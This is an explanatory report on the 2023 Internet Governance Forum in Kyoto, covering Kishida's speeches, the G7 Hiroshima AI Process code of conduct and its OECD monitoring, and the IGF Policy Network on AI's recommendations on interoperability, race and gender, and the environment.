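# The 2023 Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto and its debates on artificial intelligence

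## What was the Kyoto forum, and what did Kishida say in opening it?

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. Governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups take part, and the forum makes no binding decisions. Its 18th annual meeting ran from 8 to 12 October 2023 at the Kyoto International Conference Center, with Japan as host for the first time. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida spoke twice on the morning of 9 October. He first gave a short welcome at the opening ceremony, about the internet and the kind of forum Japan wanted for discussing it. He then gave a keynote on generative AI, software that produces text, images and other content on request, which contained all of Japan's proposals for AI rules.

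### Where the forum came from and how it works

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Internet governance was one of the most controversial issues at the summit, according to the IGF's *About IGF FAQs*. The governments left much of the dispute unresolved, but in the Tunis Agenda they asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a new forum for policy dialogue. The agenda is available in *World Summit on the Information Society*, the summit archive of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The forum first met in Athens in 2006. Its 21st meeting opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026, according to *Registration opens for IGF 2026 in Nairobi*, an announcement by the civil society project CADE.

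The Tunis Agenda also explains why the forum cannot decide anything. Paragraph 35 calls authority over public policy for the internet "the sovereign right of States", while recognizing important roles for companies and civil society. Paragraph 77 describes the forum as a "non-binding process" that has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution and stays out of the internet's technical operations. The forum's mandate allows recommendations "where appropriate", but it adopts no resolutions and makes no treaties. The main written result of the 2023 meeting, the Kyoto IGF Messages, summarizes points that people raised in the sessions.

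This way of working is called the multistakeholder approach, in which governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society discuss policy together. At the IGF they do so as equals, so a student group can question a minister. That equality ends with the meeting, because only some participants can then pass a law or change a product. The forum claims only to inform and inspire those who make the decisions.

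Two items in the forum's mandate gave it a fair claim to take up AI in Kyoto, though the Tunis Agenda's chapter on internet governance contains nothing about AI. Governments had asked the forum to discuss issues that fall within no existing body's scope, and to identify emerging issues and bring them to the attention of the relevant bodies and the public.

Attendance is open, and there is no membership. Formally, the meeting admits organisations accredited by the World Summit or the UN's Economic and Social Council, and other institutions and individuals with proven expertise in the field. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *FAQs*, the host government pays for the conference, while voluntary donations pay for a small secretariat in Geneva. The forum's *IGF 2023 Summary* lists the European Commission, several European governments, Meta and AT&T among the 2023 donors, so some of the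 companies whose conduct the forum discusses also help to fund it.

A Multistakeholder Advisory Group, whose 40 members the Secretary-General appoints, draws up the programme. It begins with a public call for themes and then invites anyone to propose a session. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Workshop Submission and Review Process* sets out what happened next to workshops, the largest category:

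1. The secretariat threw out incomplete proposals, including any with fewer than three provisionally confirmed speakers or with speakers all of one gender.
2. Members of the advisory group graded the rest on topic, content, policy questions, plans for involving people on site and online, and diversity. A proposal's score was the average of its grades. Members could not submit workshops of their own.
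3. The group met in July to balance the programme. It could rescue a promising proposal with a middling score, or accept similar ones on condition that they merged.

The secretariat received 434 workshop proposals and screened out 36, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Workshop Proposals*, and the advisory group accepted 80 of the remaining 398, or one in five. The high-level panels, including the AI panel at which Kishida gave his keynote, were not chosen this way. Japan organised them jointly with the UN, so the AI panel's line-up is weaker evidence than the workshop list of what the wider IGF community wanted to hear.

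### The programme and the people

The forum's theme was "The Internet We Want – Empowering All People", and it had eight sub-themes. One covered AI and other emerging technologies. The others covered cybersecurity and online safety, the handling of data, unequal access to digital technology, human rights, the environment, global cooperation on digital policy, and the risk of the internet splitting into separate networks. The organisers counted 355 sessions over the five days, including 78 workshops, 44 lightning talks, 45 events on the preliminary day and five high-level panels.

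Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of the Internet Governance Forum Kyoto 2023* (2023), reported 6,279 people on site, the most in the forum's history, and 3,000 or more online. The statistics annex of the forum's summary gives the same numbers. The forum's *IGF 2023 participation and programme statistics* shows that the on-site figure counts people who collected a badge at the venue, which makes it reliable.

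The largest reported total, 11,145, is the number of people who registered, although a foreword to the summary treats all of them as active participants. The Internet Governance Forum's *Draft IGF 2023 Summary* (2023), which the secretariat issued on the closing day, gives lower, preliminary figures of 5,500 on site and 2,500 online.

The forum drew a large crowd, with 57% of participants coming from the Asia-Pacific region and 8% from Africa. The African presence was much smaller than in 2022, when Addis Ababa was the host. The private sector was the biggest group at 37%, ahead of civil society at 24% and governments at 16%. Two thirds of participants were attending for the first time. The UN paid travel support to 125 people from developing countries, and 60% of the remote hubs, where people gathered to follow the meeting online, were in Africa. Japan chaired the G7, the group of seven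 large advanced economies, that year and planned to use Kyoto to hear from beyond it. Many people from outside the G7 did attend, though many of them came from Japan's own region.

AI was prominent in the forum's planned programme. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Workshops* (2023) lists 13 workshops under AI and emerging technologies, one fewer than under cybersecurity, the theme with the most. One of the 13 was about blockchain, and the others covered standards for AI, human rights, child rights, warfare and the competition between governments to set the rules. Other themes also included AI sessions, such as one on deepfakes and one on AI as a public good in Africa.

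AI drew so much attention because ChatGPT had been public for less than a year and governments were still working out what to do about it. At the AI panel, Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, deputy head of the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries, called the public availability of generative AI a "watershed moment", according to the live captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023). In *UN Internet Governance Forum Focuses on AI* (2023), Larry Magid, who moderated one of several panels on AI, described policy experts and officials as "fixated" on the subject. War had broken out in the Middle East the day before the meeting began, and Digital Watch's closing report on the debates, *IGF 2023* (2023), records that cybersecurity in wartime and false information also became prominent topics as a result.

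### Three UN decisions in the background

UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the forum by video instead of traveling to Kyoto. In *Secretary-General's video message to the Internet Governance Forum*, Guterres (2023) named three areas for action: bringing online the 2.6 billion people who still had no internet access; closing a "governance gap", in part by giving more weight to the IGF and other digital bodies and aligning their work better; and strengthening a human-rights approach to digital cooperation.

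Guterres's message mentioned AI in one sentence, which said he was appointing a High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence that would give preliminary recommendations by the end of 2023. The next sentence was about the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy that he hoped governments would adopt at a summit in September 2024. Both plans were potentially awkward for the forum. Guterres praised the IGF and asked for more support for it, but the new advice on AI was to come from a body he chose, and governments were to agree on the Compact among themselves, so the IGF might at most contribute to them.

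IISD's *Internet Governance Forum Pivots to Global Digital Compact* (2023), a news report from a sustainable development institute, says the outcomes of Kyoto "will provide a framework" for the Global Digital Compact. The forum's own summary is more cautious and says its organisers expected the Kyoto IGF Messages "to broadly inform" those drafting the Compact. The weaker wording fits the forum's mandate better.

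The third decision concerned the IGF's survival. Its mandate was temporary. Governments had renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten more in 2015, and the next review was due in 2025. Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general whose department runs the IGF secretariat, raised this directly from the stage. The United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Opening Session of 18th Internet Governance Forum, Kyoto* (2023) gives the three questions that Li asked participants to consider during the week:

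- Has the IGF delivered on its mandate and purpose?
- How can the internet better support and speed up the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030?
- How can the IGF best support the preparation of the Global Digital Compact and of the 2024 summit, and the follow-up to both?

Li also asked for "points of convergence and consensus", which are hard to reach at a meeting that doesn't negotiate agreements. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original engineers and chair of the forum's Leadership Panel, raised a related concern, telling the forum that participants kept describing the internet they wanted and now had to work out how to get it. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* made the forum's mandate permanent in December 2025. That was not assured in October 2023, and a successful meeting on the most talked-about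 technology of the year was useful for the IGF's record.

### Kishida's opening address

The ceremony began at 10:30 with a digital Kabuki performance. Guterres's video and Li's remarks followed, and then Kishida spoke for a few minutes. *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023) provides an official but provisional translation of his speech.

Kishida began by saying that the forum's "open, democratic, and inclusive processes" were in line with Japan's basic values. He then said that the internet drives economic growth, gives people a place for free expression and access to information, and is "extremely important as the foundation of democratic society". He also considered a "free and unfragmented Internet" essential for dealing with problems of development, health and security. Fragmentation here means governments or companies splitting the global network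 into parts that are walled off from each other. Kishida named no country. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, was a little more pointed at the same forum, and warned of the spread of models in which the state is at the centre and filters what people can see.

Kishida then listed "illegal and harmful information, including disinformation, cyber attacks, and cyber crime" as threats to people's safety and to free economic and social activity. He said that if people from all over the world pooled their knowledge through the multistakeholder approach, "we can maximize the benefits of the Internet while reducing risks". His address did not propose a law, a treaty or a new institution to deal with any of these harms.

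The closest Kishida came to a policy was Data Free Flow with Trust, the Japanese government's phrase for letting data cross borders freely while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property, so that people are willing to share it. He argued that this would work only if the internet stayed "open, free, global, interoperable, secure, and reliable". Kono Taro, the digital minister, spoke on a high-level panel about the idea in Kyoto. Kishida also promised that Japan would continue to support internet governance by many kinds of participants.

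Kishida did not mention AI in the address. Accounts of the day often merge it with his keynote. The two are easy to confuse because he gave both in the same hall within the hour, both mention disinformation, and the forum's captions run them together on a single page. The Prime Minister's Office published them separately, but under the same main title.

The captions are a poor source for quotation. They come with a warning about transcription errors. In them, Kishida recommends the hospitality of "Tokyo" to an audience in Kyoto, and Guterres warns against a retreat into "silence" instead of "silos". A more important error, in the keynote, changes who the G7's code of conduct is for. The captions have "organized nations developing advanced AI systems", which would make the code a set of rules for states. The official text of the keynote, also in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Internet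 Governance Forum 2023* (2023), has "developers of advanced AI systems".

In his welcome, Kishida said that the way to handle a risky technology was to hear from everyone with a stake in it. In the keynote he then applied this to the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on common rules for advanced AI. The G7 would use the forum to gather views from outside the group.

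## What did Japan present on generative AI, and how did the panel respond?

In Kyoto, Japan presented two unfinished, voluntary G7 texts: guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI, and a code of conduct that would spell out how to follow them. The speakers on the AI panel were supportive, although those from Brazil and the ITU wanted the project to do more for poorer countries and to involve the UN. The G7 adopted the texts three weeks later with little change from the earlier drafts, so the panel could have had little effect on them.

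### From the Hiroshima summit to the September draft

The G7's work on AI in 2023 began with a disagreement among its members. Yoichi Iida, a senior official at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, explained this at a session the ministry ran on 8 October, the day before the panel. According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholoder cooperation to maximize benefits of genAI* (2023), Japan wanted to bridge the gap between the EU, which was preparing a binding AI law, and members such as Japan and the United States, which preferred non-binding guidance. Japan first pressed the Europeans to accept that it was important to leave innovation fairly free. The two sides struggled to find a "landing point", so the G7 agreed instead on interoperability, which means that different countries' rules should work together without being identical.

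Iida said generative AI came up "all of a sudden" in March or April, and the G7 digital ministers, who met on 29 and 30 April, did not have enough time to deal with it. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the G7 leaders told their ministers to continue the work until the end of the year, and it became the Hiroshima AI Process. The leaders also accepted that approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary", according to Reuters' *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (2023).

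Officials then held dozens of online meetings. In a ministers' statement of 7 September, the G7 (2023) committed to writing the principles and the code, and briefly listed ten possible principles for developers. The principles covered safety measures before release, fixing weaknesses after release, reporting what a system can and cannot do, sharing information, publishing risk-management policies, security, watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content, research on risks, using AI on problems such as climate change, and technical standards. Each jurisdiction could apply them through law, voluntary commitments or both, so neither the EU nor Japan had to give up its approach.

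### What Kishida and Suzuki presented

In his keynote on 9 October, Kishida promised support for AI before he turned to its risks. According to the translation by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, the government would put together an economic package by the end of the month. The package would support computing services, medical uses, small firms that wanted to adopt AI, and the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products.

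The only specific risks he named were sophisticated fake images and disinformation. He suggested technology that can "prove and confirm the originator of the information". Jun Murai, a Keio University professor known as the father of Japan's internet, later told the panel about Originator Profile, a Japanese industry project to authenticate the sources of information on the web. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, pointed out in the same discussion that authenticated information can still be false.

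Kishida wanted the principles and code for developers, which were more urgent, ready for an online G7 summit that autumn. Principles for "all AI actors", including the companies and people that deploy and use AI, were due by the end of 2023. He said Japan would lead the creation of "international rules" that let everyone, including the Global South (a loose term for developing and formerly colonised countries), benefit from safe AI.

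Junji Suzuki, the minister for internal affairs and communications, then gave the panel more detail. According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *High Level Leaders Session on AI* (2023), he sorted the developers' draft duties into three groups:

1. Developers should identify and reduce risks before they bring a system to market, and continue to do so afterwards.
2. They should disclose their systems' capabilities, limits and proper use, publish their policies on privacy and AI governance, and share information and good practice with others.
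3. They should invest in research and technical safeguards, such as digital watermarks. Suzuki also included here the use of AI against problems such as climate change, and a duty to make sure that the data fed into a system is appropriate.

The duty on data was not in the ministers' September list. The draft had therefore already changed before any panellist spoke.

### Ressa's objection and the risks that speakers mentioned

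Two other keynote speakers came between Kishida and Suzuki. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner who runs the Philippine news site Rappler, gave the angriest speech of the morning. She called social media "the first human contact with AI". She said its designers had built it to hold people's attention, that lies spread faster on it than facts, and that authoritarians had exploited this. She demanded that companies stop building bias into their code and called for an end to "surveillance for profit", the business of tracking people and selling their attention. She also described journalism as an antidote to tyranny.

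Google and Meta, which both make most of their money from advertising, each had an executive on the panel that followed. Neither executive addressed Ressa's point about business models. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, presented AI as part of the solution to bad content. He said that hate speech made up only one or two of every 10,000 pieces of content on Facebook, and that AI had cut it by about 60% in 18 to 24 months. These figures don't address Ressa's main complaint, which was about disinformation and the incentives behind it.

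The panel mentioned existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, only in passing. Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen of the OECD said that "some even talk about existential threats" and moved on. Clegg acknowledged talk of AI developing its own agency but preferred to deal with the "here and now", especially agreeing on ways to detect AI-generated images before the 2024 elections. He later compared large language models to a "giant auto complete system" and said that people in the debate credited them with an intelligence they lacked, and no one on stage argued the opposite.

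### What the panel wanted from the drafts

Kishida left after the keynotes, so it was Suzuki who heard the panel's advice. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo moderated. She put ten prepared questions to particular panellists, who had a few minutes for each answer, and took no questions from the audience.

Besides Suzuki, the officials on stage came from Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore, so Japan heard from governments outside the G7. Three of the nine panellists worked for Google or Meta, counting Vint Cerf, a Google vice-president who also chaired the Leadership Panel. The panel had no civil society organisation, although Kishida had just described the session as an example of discussion that included civil society.

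Clegg wanted companies to share foundation models as widely as possible. Otherwise, he said, only a few institutions with enough money, chips and data would have the technology. He said that Meta's openly released language model, Llama 2, had been used around 30 million times, and that a Japanese company had built a strong Japanese-language model with it. Walker was more cautious. He listed security versus openness among the "hard tradeoffs" for democracies to discuss, and wanted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, kept secure when necessary and made available when possible. But Clegg had also said "where possible", so they may have disagreed less than it sounded. Neither answered the difficult question of which models are too dangerous to release.

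Cerf wanted developers to disclose where their training material came from, how they had used it and under what conditions a system would misbehave. He admitted that misbehaviour was getting harder to predict because the systems are complex and work by probability. Denise Wong of IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and communications, asked for information on the type of training data and on how developers had tested a model. She also wanted users to know a model's limits and whether developers would reuse what they typed into it. She thought governments and industry should first agree on who is responsible for what, as is common in software development. Wong's list would be easier to turn into a standard form, but outsiders would learn more about copyright and data quality from Cerf's.

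Murai and Cerf also approached monitoring differently. Murai wanted organisations to assess themselves, third parties to check them, and governments to pay for research and education. Cerf asked what anyone would measure. Google could easily see that a system it had trained to manage a data centre's cooling saved 40% of the power, but he knew of no equally clear measure of whether a language model had answered a question well. He suggested starting with safety in high-risk uses. Murai's proposal faces the same problem, since third parties would also need something to measure.

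Luciano Mazza of Brazil's foreign ministry made the fullest case for developing countries. A few companies, mostly in the G7, had developed the large language models, and he thought it unrealistic to expect every country to have a company like OpenAI. He wanted developers to adjust model training to local circumstances, and he wanted countries to encourage local firms that build applications. He also wanted the G7 to count a widening digital divide as one of the risks of AI.

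Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU, began, like Guterres, by talking about people who were still offline. She asked the G7 to include universal connectivity in its principles and code, perhaps with commitments from companies on skills and the gender gap. She also wanted the texts to be based on technical standards, and the G7 to use the UN as a "catalyst". Nezar Patria, Indonesia's vice-minister for communications, described his country's AI strategy and planned ethics guidelines, and offered Indonesia as a "bridge builder" between countries at different stages. When Ema asked how to involve more people in the G7 texts, he said this was still a big question for Indonesia too.

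Amrita Choudhury, who works for an Indian civil society organisation, had criticised the G7's role more bluntly at the ministry's session the day before. She said that it would be good for the Hiroshima process to expand because it remained "an exclusive club of seven countries". Iida replied that the G7 had never tried to be exclusive. Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023) records that Choudhury preferred frameworks and best practices to restrictions that might hold back small firms. Daisuke Hayashi of the World Bank warned that agreement was already difficult among the G7 and would be harder with more countries.

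### How much support was there?

The Internet Governance Forum's official summary, *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins by recording that participants expressed "support for and expectations from" the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said much the same. This is a fair description of the mood. Walker saluted Japan's leadership, Wong was "very supportive", Patria praised the effort to reach beyond the G7, and Mazza commended Japan for making the process open and inclusive.

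Mazza was supportive but wanted the discussions to expand "in due course" to multilateral spaces, and mentioned the UN talks on the Global Digital Compact. He worried that too many institutions would each develop their own approach to AI. The summary includes only a milder suggestion, that the process should involve more stakeholders, including private companies and countries outside the G7. The G7 could do that and still write the rules itself. The summary also leaves out Ressa's demands.

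Ema mostly asked how to fill in and apply the drafts. She did not ask whether a voluntary code was enough or whether the G7 was the right body to write it, so the discussion is weak evidence that the panel supported either idea.

### What reached the final texts

Suzuki and Věra Jourová of the European Commission launched a consultation on the code during Jourová's visit to Kyoto, according to EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023). The Commission's survey ran for one week from 13 October and was based on the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), which by then contained 11 principles. Japan held its own public consultation from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles* (2023). The leaders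 of the G7 (2023) welcomed the final texts on 30 October, six days before Japan's consultation closed.

The table traces the main suggestions from the panel through the three stages.

| Suggestion in Kyoto | 7 September list | 13 October draft | Texts of 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks or labels for AI content (Clegg, Wong) | Yes | Yes | Yes, "where technically feasible" |
| Common standards for detecting AI content (Clegg) | Only separate items on watermarks and standards | Standards "including for watermarking" | Yes, the code has interoperable standards |
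| Technical standards (Bogdan-Martin) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about training data (Cerf, Wong) | No | Yes, where "appropriate" | Yes in the principles, weaker in the code |
| Monitoring (Murai) | No | Pledge to develop tools | Same pledge, plus self-assessment in the code |
| Digital literacy (Walker, Patria) | No | Yes | Yes, with more detail in the code |
| Universal connectivity (Bogdan-Martin) | No | No | No |
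| Models adapted to local circumstances (Mazza) | No | No | No |

The September list already included watermarks and technical standards, so those did not come from the panel. Training data and monitoring did not appear until the draft of 13 October, but the G7 was probably working on both before the panel met, since Suzuki had included data in his presentation and Ema's prepared questions mentioned both controls on data and tools for monitoring. Digital literacy is more likely to have come from the panel, because Walker and Patria both raised it four days before the new draft came out, but the drafts do not show who proposed what.

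Some of the later changes also fit what people had said in Kyoto. Clegg had warned that the technical details of detecting AI content were very difficult, and the final texts call for detection only where it is technically feasible. Murai had asked for self-assessment, and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* encourages it. But the Commission's survey is an equally plausible source. The copy completed by the accounting firm EY (2023) lists self-assessment as a possible answer on monitoring. In high-risk cases, EY wanted independent checks as well.

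The code's most specific safety provisions call for tests that none of the panellists had asked for. Under the code, developers should test whether their systems could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether they have offensive cyber capabilities, and whether they can copy themselves or train other models.

The G7 weakened the wording elsewhere. The October draft's principle on "data input controls and audits" became "data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* still support "appropriate transparency of training datasets". In the code, transparency is only one of several measures developers could take, so a company could follow the code without revealing the sources Cerf had asked about. On Clegg and Walker's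 question about openness, the code calls for developers to store the weights of advanced models securely and limit access to them to prevent "unsanctioned release", but it does not settle when a company should release them deliberately.

The code also provides no remedy for people whom AI has already harmed. In *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, Shrishak (2023) objected on behalf of an Irish civil liberties group that the principles gave these people no way to complain to a regulator or go to court. The G7's answer in both texts was that organisations should follow the voluntary actions while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" regulation.

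The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, the G7 document for Kishida's other deadline, contained less new material. It applies the same 11 principles to everyone involved with AI, with allowances for their different roles.

### Monitoring the code since 2023

The promised monitoring took more than a year to start. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD launched the scheme on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer questions about each of the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes their reports.

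Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that had committed to take part, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not among them, although Clegg had told the Kyoto panel that "transparency, transparency, transparency" was the most important thing to deliver.

Taking part is voluntary, and a published report is not an OECD endorsement or certification, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes. The scheme is therefore close to the self-assessment that Murai described, without the independent checks he also wanted. Lucia Russo of the OECD defended it at the 2025 forum, saying that it lets companies show what they are doing to act on the principles and that companies and governments can learn from the reports, according to Digital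 Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). Both benefits depend on companies describing their own conduct accurately.

Participation has been modest. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the total was still 25 organisations on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, a civil society group that follows the scheme. On 28 May, the OECD launched a second version of the framework in Paris, designed to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). Organisations can now report at any time, and the next review will cover reports received by 1 September 2026. The OECD has already started publishing analyses of the new reports, including *Governing agentic AI*, on how organisations manage AI systems that carry out tasks on their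 own.

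## What did the forum's own AI network recommend?

The Policy Network on AI (PNAI), an open working group of the IGF, wrote its first report while the G7 was drafting its voluntary code. It published the report in October 2023 and discussed it in Kyoto on 11 October. The report made recommendations on race and gender, the environment, and how different countries' AI rules could work together. The network wanted more mandatory requirements than the G7 did, including reporting of AI's environmental impact. But it seldom specified who should act, and several of the report's case studies were too thin to support its conclusions.

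### How the network wrote its report

The idea for the IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence came from the previous year's forum. According to the network's *Strengthening multi-stakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023), the Addis Ababa Messages of 2022 suggested a policy network that would "review the implementation of different principles with appropriate tools and metrics". The network instead surveyed existing policies and wrote new recommendations, without measuring whether anyone was following the old ones.

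The network launched in May 2023 and anyone could join. By July it had three drafting teams and 183 mailing-list subscribers, according to a meeting summary from the Internet Governance Forum. The work had five phases:

1. Members discussed what to cover and chose three subjects, because they thought a few detailed chapters would be more useful than a survey of all AI policy.
2. They gathered published research and invited experts to speak on monthly calls.
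3. Each team drafted a chapter and shared its progress with the whole network.
4. The network sent the draft to the wider IGF community for comment.
5. The network edited the report in response to the comments and published it.

The whole effort took six months, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *PNAI Policy Brief 2024* page. The end was rushed. The consultation draft is dated 19 September, and according to the Internet Governance Forum (2023), members were still discussing the consultation on 26 September, two weeks before the panel in Kyoto. The haste shows in the final text, where one recommendation on climate technology has the title of a UNESCO document stuck in the middle of a sentence.

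The report lists 38 volunteer authors and an editor, Maikki Sipinen, a consultant to the IGF secretariat. Many came from universities and civil society groups, and others from governments, the OECD, UNESCO and the ITU. Two worked for Kaspersky and SenseTime, but none worked for Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. Industry therefore made up a much smaller share of the authors than of the high-level AI panel. One of the network's two facilitators was Amrita Choudhury, who had criticised the G7 as an exclusive club.

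The network chose to look at AI policy from the viewpoint of the Global South because most existing frameworks came from the Global North or were meant for it. It cited a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, in which the United States, the UK and Japan were heavily represented. It also cited the Latin American group Derechos Digitales, which found little public participation in the region's national AI strategies. Poorer countries supply the AI industry with minerals, energy, data and labour, and the network argued that leaving them out of the debate also hides the problems they would raise. It admitted that the IGF has some of the same faults, since travel is expensive, internet connections are poor in many places and most discussion is in English.

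### Making different AI rules work together

The network defined interoperability of AI governance as a framework with three parts:

- the tools, measures and mechanisms that guide how people develop AI
- the interactions and connections between governments, companies, engineers and civil society
- agreed ways to communicate and cooperate.

It considered all three necessary for countries to understand and apply cross-border rules in the same way. Like the G7, it did not want every country to have identical rules.

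The drafting team acknowledged that its members agreed on this definition among themselves, without a systematic survey. That is acceptable for a working definition, but this one is so broad that it is hard to say when two countries would meet it. An OECD definition in the report's annex is easier to apply. It concerns privacy rules, and covers whether different legal systems can work together to let data cross borders while protecting it consistently. The network's definition leaves open whether one country must accept a safety test done in another, which is probably the first thing a company or regulator would ask.

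The chapter's survey of existing policies is more useful. The team found that countries and international bodies were converging on principles but diverging on how to regulate and how much influence industry should have. It thought joint research and voluntary codes were more realistic in Asia than binding law. Caribbean countries were mostly still working on data protection, although a 2021 regional roadmap had proposed an AI appeal court. The African Union had only a draft strategy. Because of these differences, the network wanted regions to cooperate at different speeds.

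The chapter ends with eight recommendations. Few of them name an addressee, but their content implies one.

| Who would have to act | What the network wanted |
|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | Agree on which problems need global action, with a focus on risks already seen in practice; cooperate on legislation, in line with human rights, and avoid needless costs from regional differences; track progress and adjust |
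| Public and private funders | Pay for international research on tools that make AI more secure, reliable, fair and easier to interpret |
| Regional bodies and countries with more developed policies | Build regional initiatives and link them globally; adapt proven practices for regions that are further behind |
| Organisations that can offer training | Run workshops, conferences and online courses so that more people can take part |
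| Supporters of the IGF | Uphold the forum and its initiatives, including the network itself |

In its first recommendation, the network chose to focus on harms that people had already observed. It gave less weight to dangers that more capable systems might bring later, although it did include "emerging risks". It also warned against an "out-of-control race" in both AI development and AI governance, but proposed no limit on what developers could build. In the last recommendation, the network was partly asking for its own work to continue.

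### Race and gender

The network's ten recommendations on race and gender were its clearest departure from the G7's voluntary approach. It wanted governments to be required to carry out impact assessments and collect data on racial discrimination in AI, and added that "a voluntary approach is not sufficient". It also wanted compulsory human rights assessments of risky applications, and regular audits to find biases that developers had missed.

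Other demands were about who takes part. National AI policies should have gender targets with deadlines and funding. Companies and oversight bodies should give representatives of affected communities seats on their committees, and funders should support grassroots groups. The remaining recommendations are for better datasets, laws that take account of gender, and transparency and accountability throughout an AI system's life.

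The network did not say who would conduct the audits, how often, or what result would count as a failure. The chapter suggests that fairness could be tested by checking whether outcomes are equally likely for different combinations of race and gender. Auditors would need data on people's race and gender to do this, and many countries do not collect it. The chapter also suggests hiding these characteristics from a system to reduce bias. Both ideas can be used together if auditors hold the data separately, but the report does not discuss this.

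The network's most striking evidence is about facial recognition, but it garbled the story. It says that Black students at MIT had to wear white masks to get into parts of the university because the software did not recognise them. The story goes back to Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Buolamwini has described a student project at MIT, unrelated to building access, in which ready-made software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask.

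The error rates are closer to the original. The network says AI systems get gender wrong for 35% of Black women's faces and 1% of white men's. These are rounded versions of the extremes in *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of three commercial products, so the network was generalizing about AI from the worst result for one product. That product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and none of the three misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

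That result was also out of date by 2023. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the same companies' products again in 2019, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between about 2% and 17%, although an Amazon product got 31% wrong. The original study is still good evidence that companies sold products without checking them on everyone, and that a public audit can push them to improve, which supports the network's call for audits. But the study doesn't measure how often software matches a face to the wrong person, the mistake that led to the arrest of Robert Williams, an innocent man whom the report also mentions.

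### Brazil's automated Emergency Aid

The chapter's most informative case is Emergency Aid, a cash benefit with a special focus on women that Brazil's government created during the Covid-19 pandemic. People applied through a mobile app, entering their name, date of birth, personal registration number, family members, work and income. An algorithm checked this information against the government's register for social programmes and the eligibility rules, then granted or refused the money with no human involved.

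The network says the system got money to a significant part of the population faster than human officials could have. Research on the early rounds suggests that the payments raised the incomes of very vulnerable people. But the databases were out of date. Someone who had just lost a job could still appear to have an income, so the algorithm rejected many people who needed help.

Those people had no administrative way to ask for a review. Most had to go to court to get a human to look at their case, and the state could not provide enough legal help for the poorest. The government saved time on the decisions but moved the hard cases to the courts, which were slower and more expensive.

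The network gives no figures for wrongful refusals and does not compare results for women and men, which makes the case an odd main example for a section on gender. Matching records against rules was enough to cause the problem, so the case also doesn't show a biased or especially sophisticated AI system. It does support a simple requirement that anyone refused by an automated system should be able to ask an official to check the decision. The ten recommendations call for accountability in automated decisions but do not include this requirement.

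### The environment, Malawi and India

The environmental chapter is about a "just twin transition", meaning a shift to digital technology and a green economy that benefits everyone. The IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence put its recommendations in four groups:

1. Countries should share environmental data, AI models and tools more fairly. The network took up Data Free Flow with Trust, the idea Kishida had promoted in his opening address, but wanted a "decolonial" version that takes account of past exploitation and of who sets the rules.
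2. Poorer countries should get climate technology, training and less predatory loans and investment, and local experts should lead their data projects.
3. Environmental and data policies should take account of gender, and women and marginalised communities should have a say in decisions.
4. Developers and data centres should reduce their own damage through efficient algorithms, renewable energy and better handling of electronic waste. Governments should make monitoring and reporting of AI's environmental impact mandatory.

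Mandatory reporting is the most concrete of these, and policymakers would need the data before they could sensibly set limits. The network did not specify whether companies should report electricity, water, emissions or waste, or whether the model's developer or the data centre's owner should be responsible for reporting. It described the energy use of large models as enormous but gave no figure, and reporting would help fill that gap.

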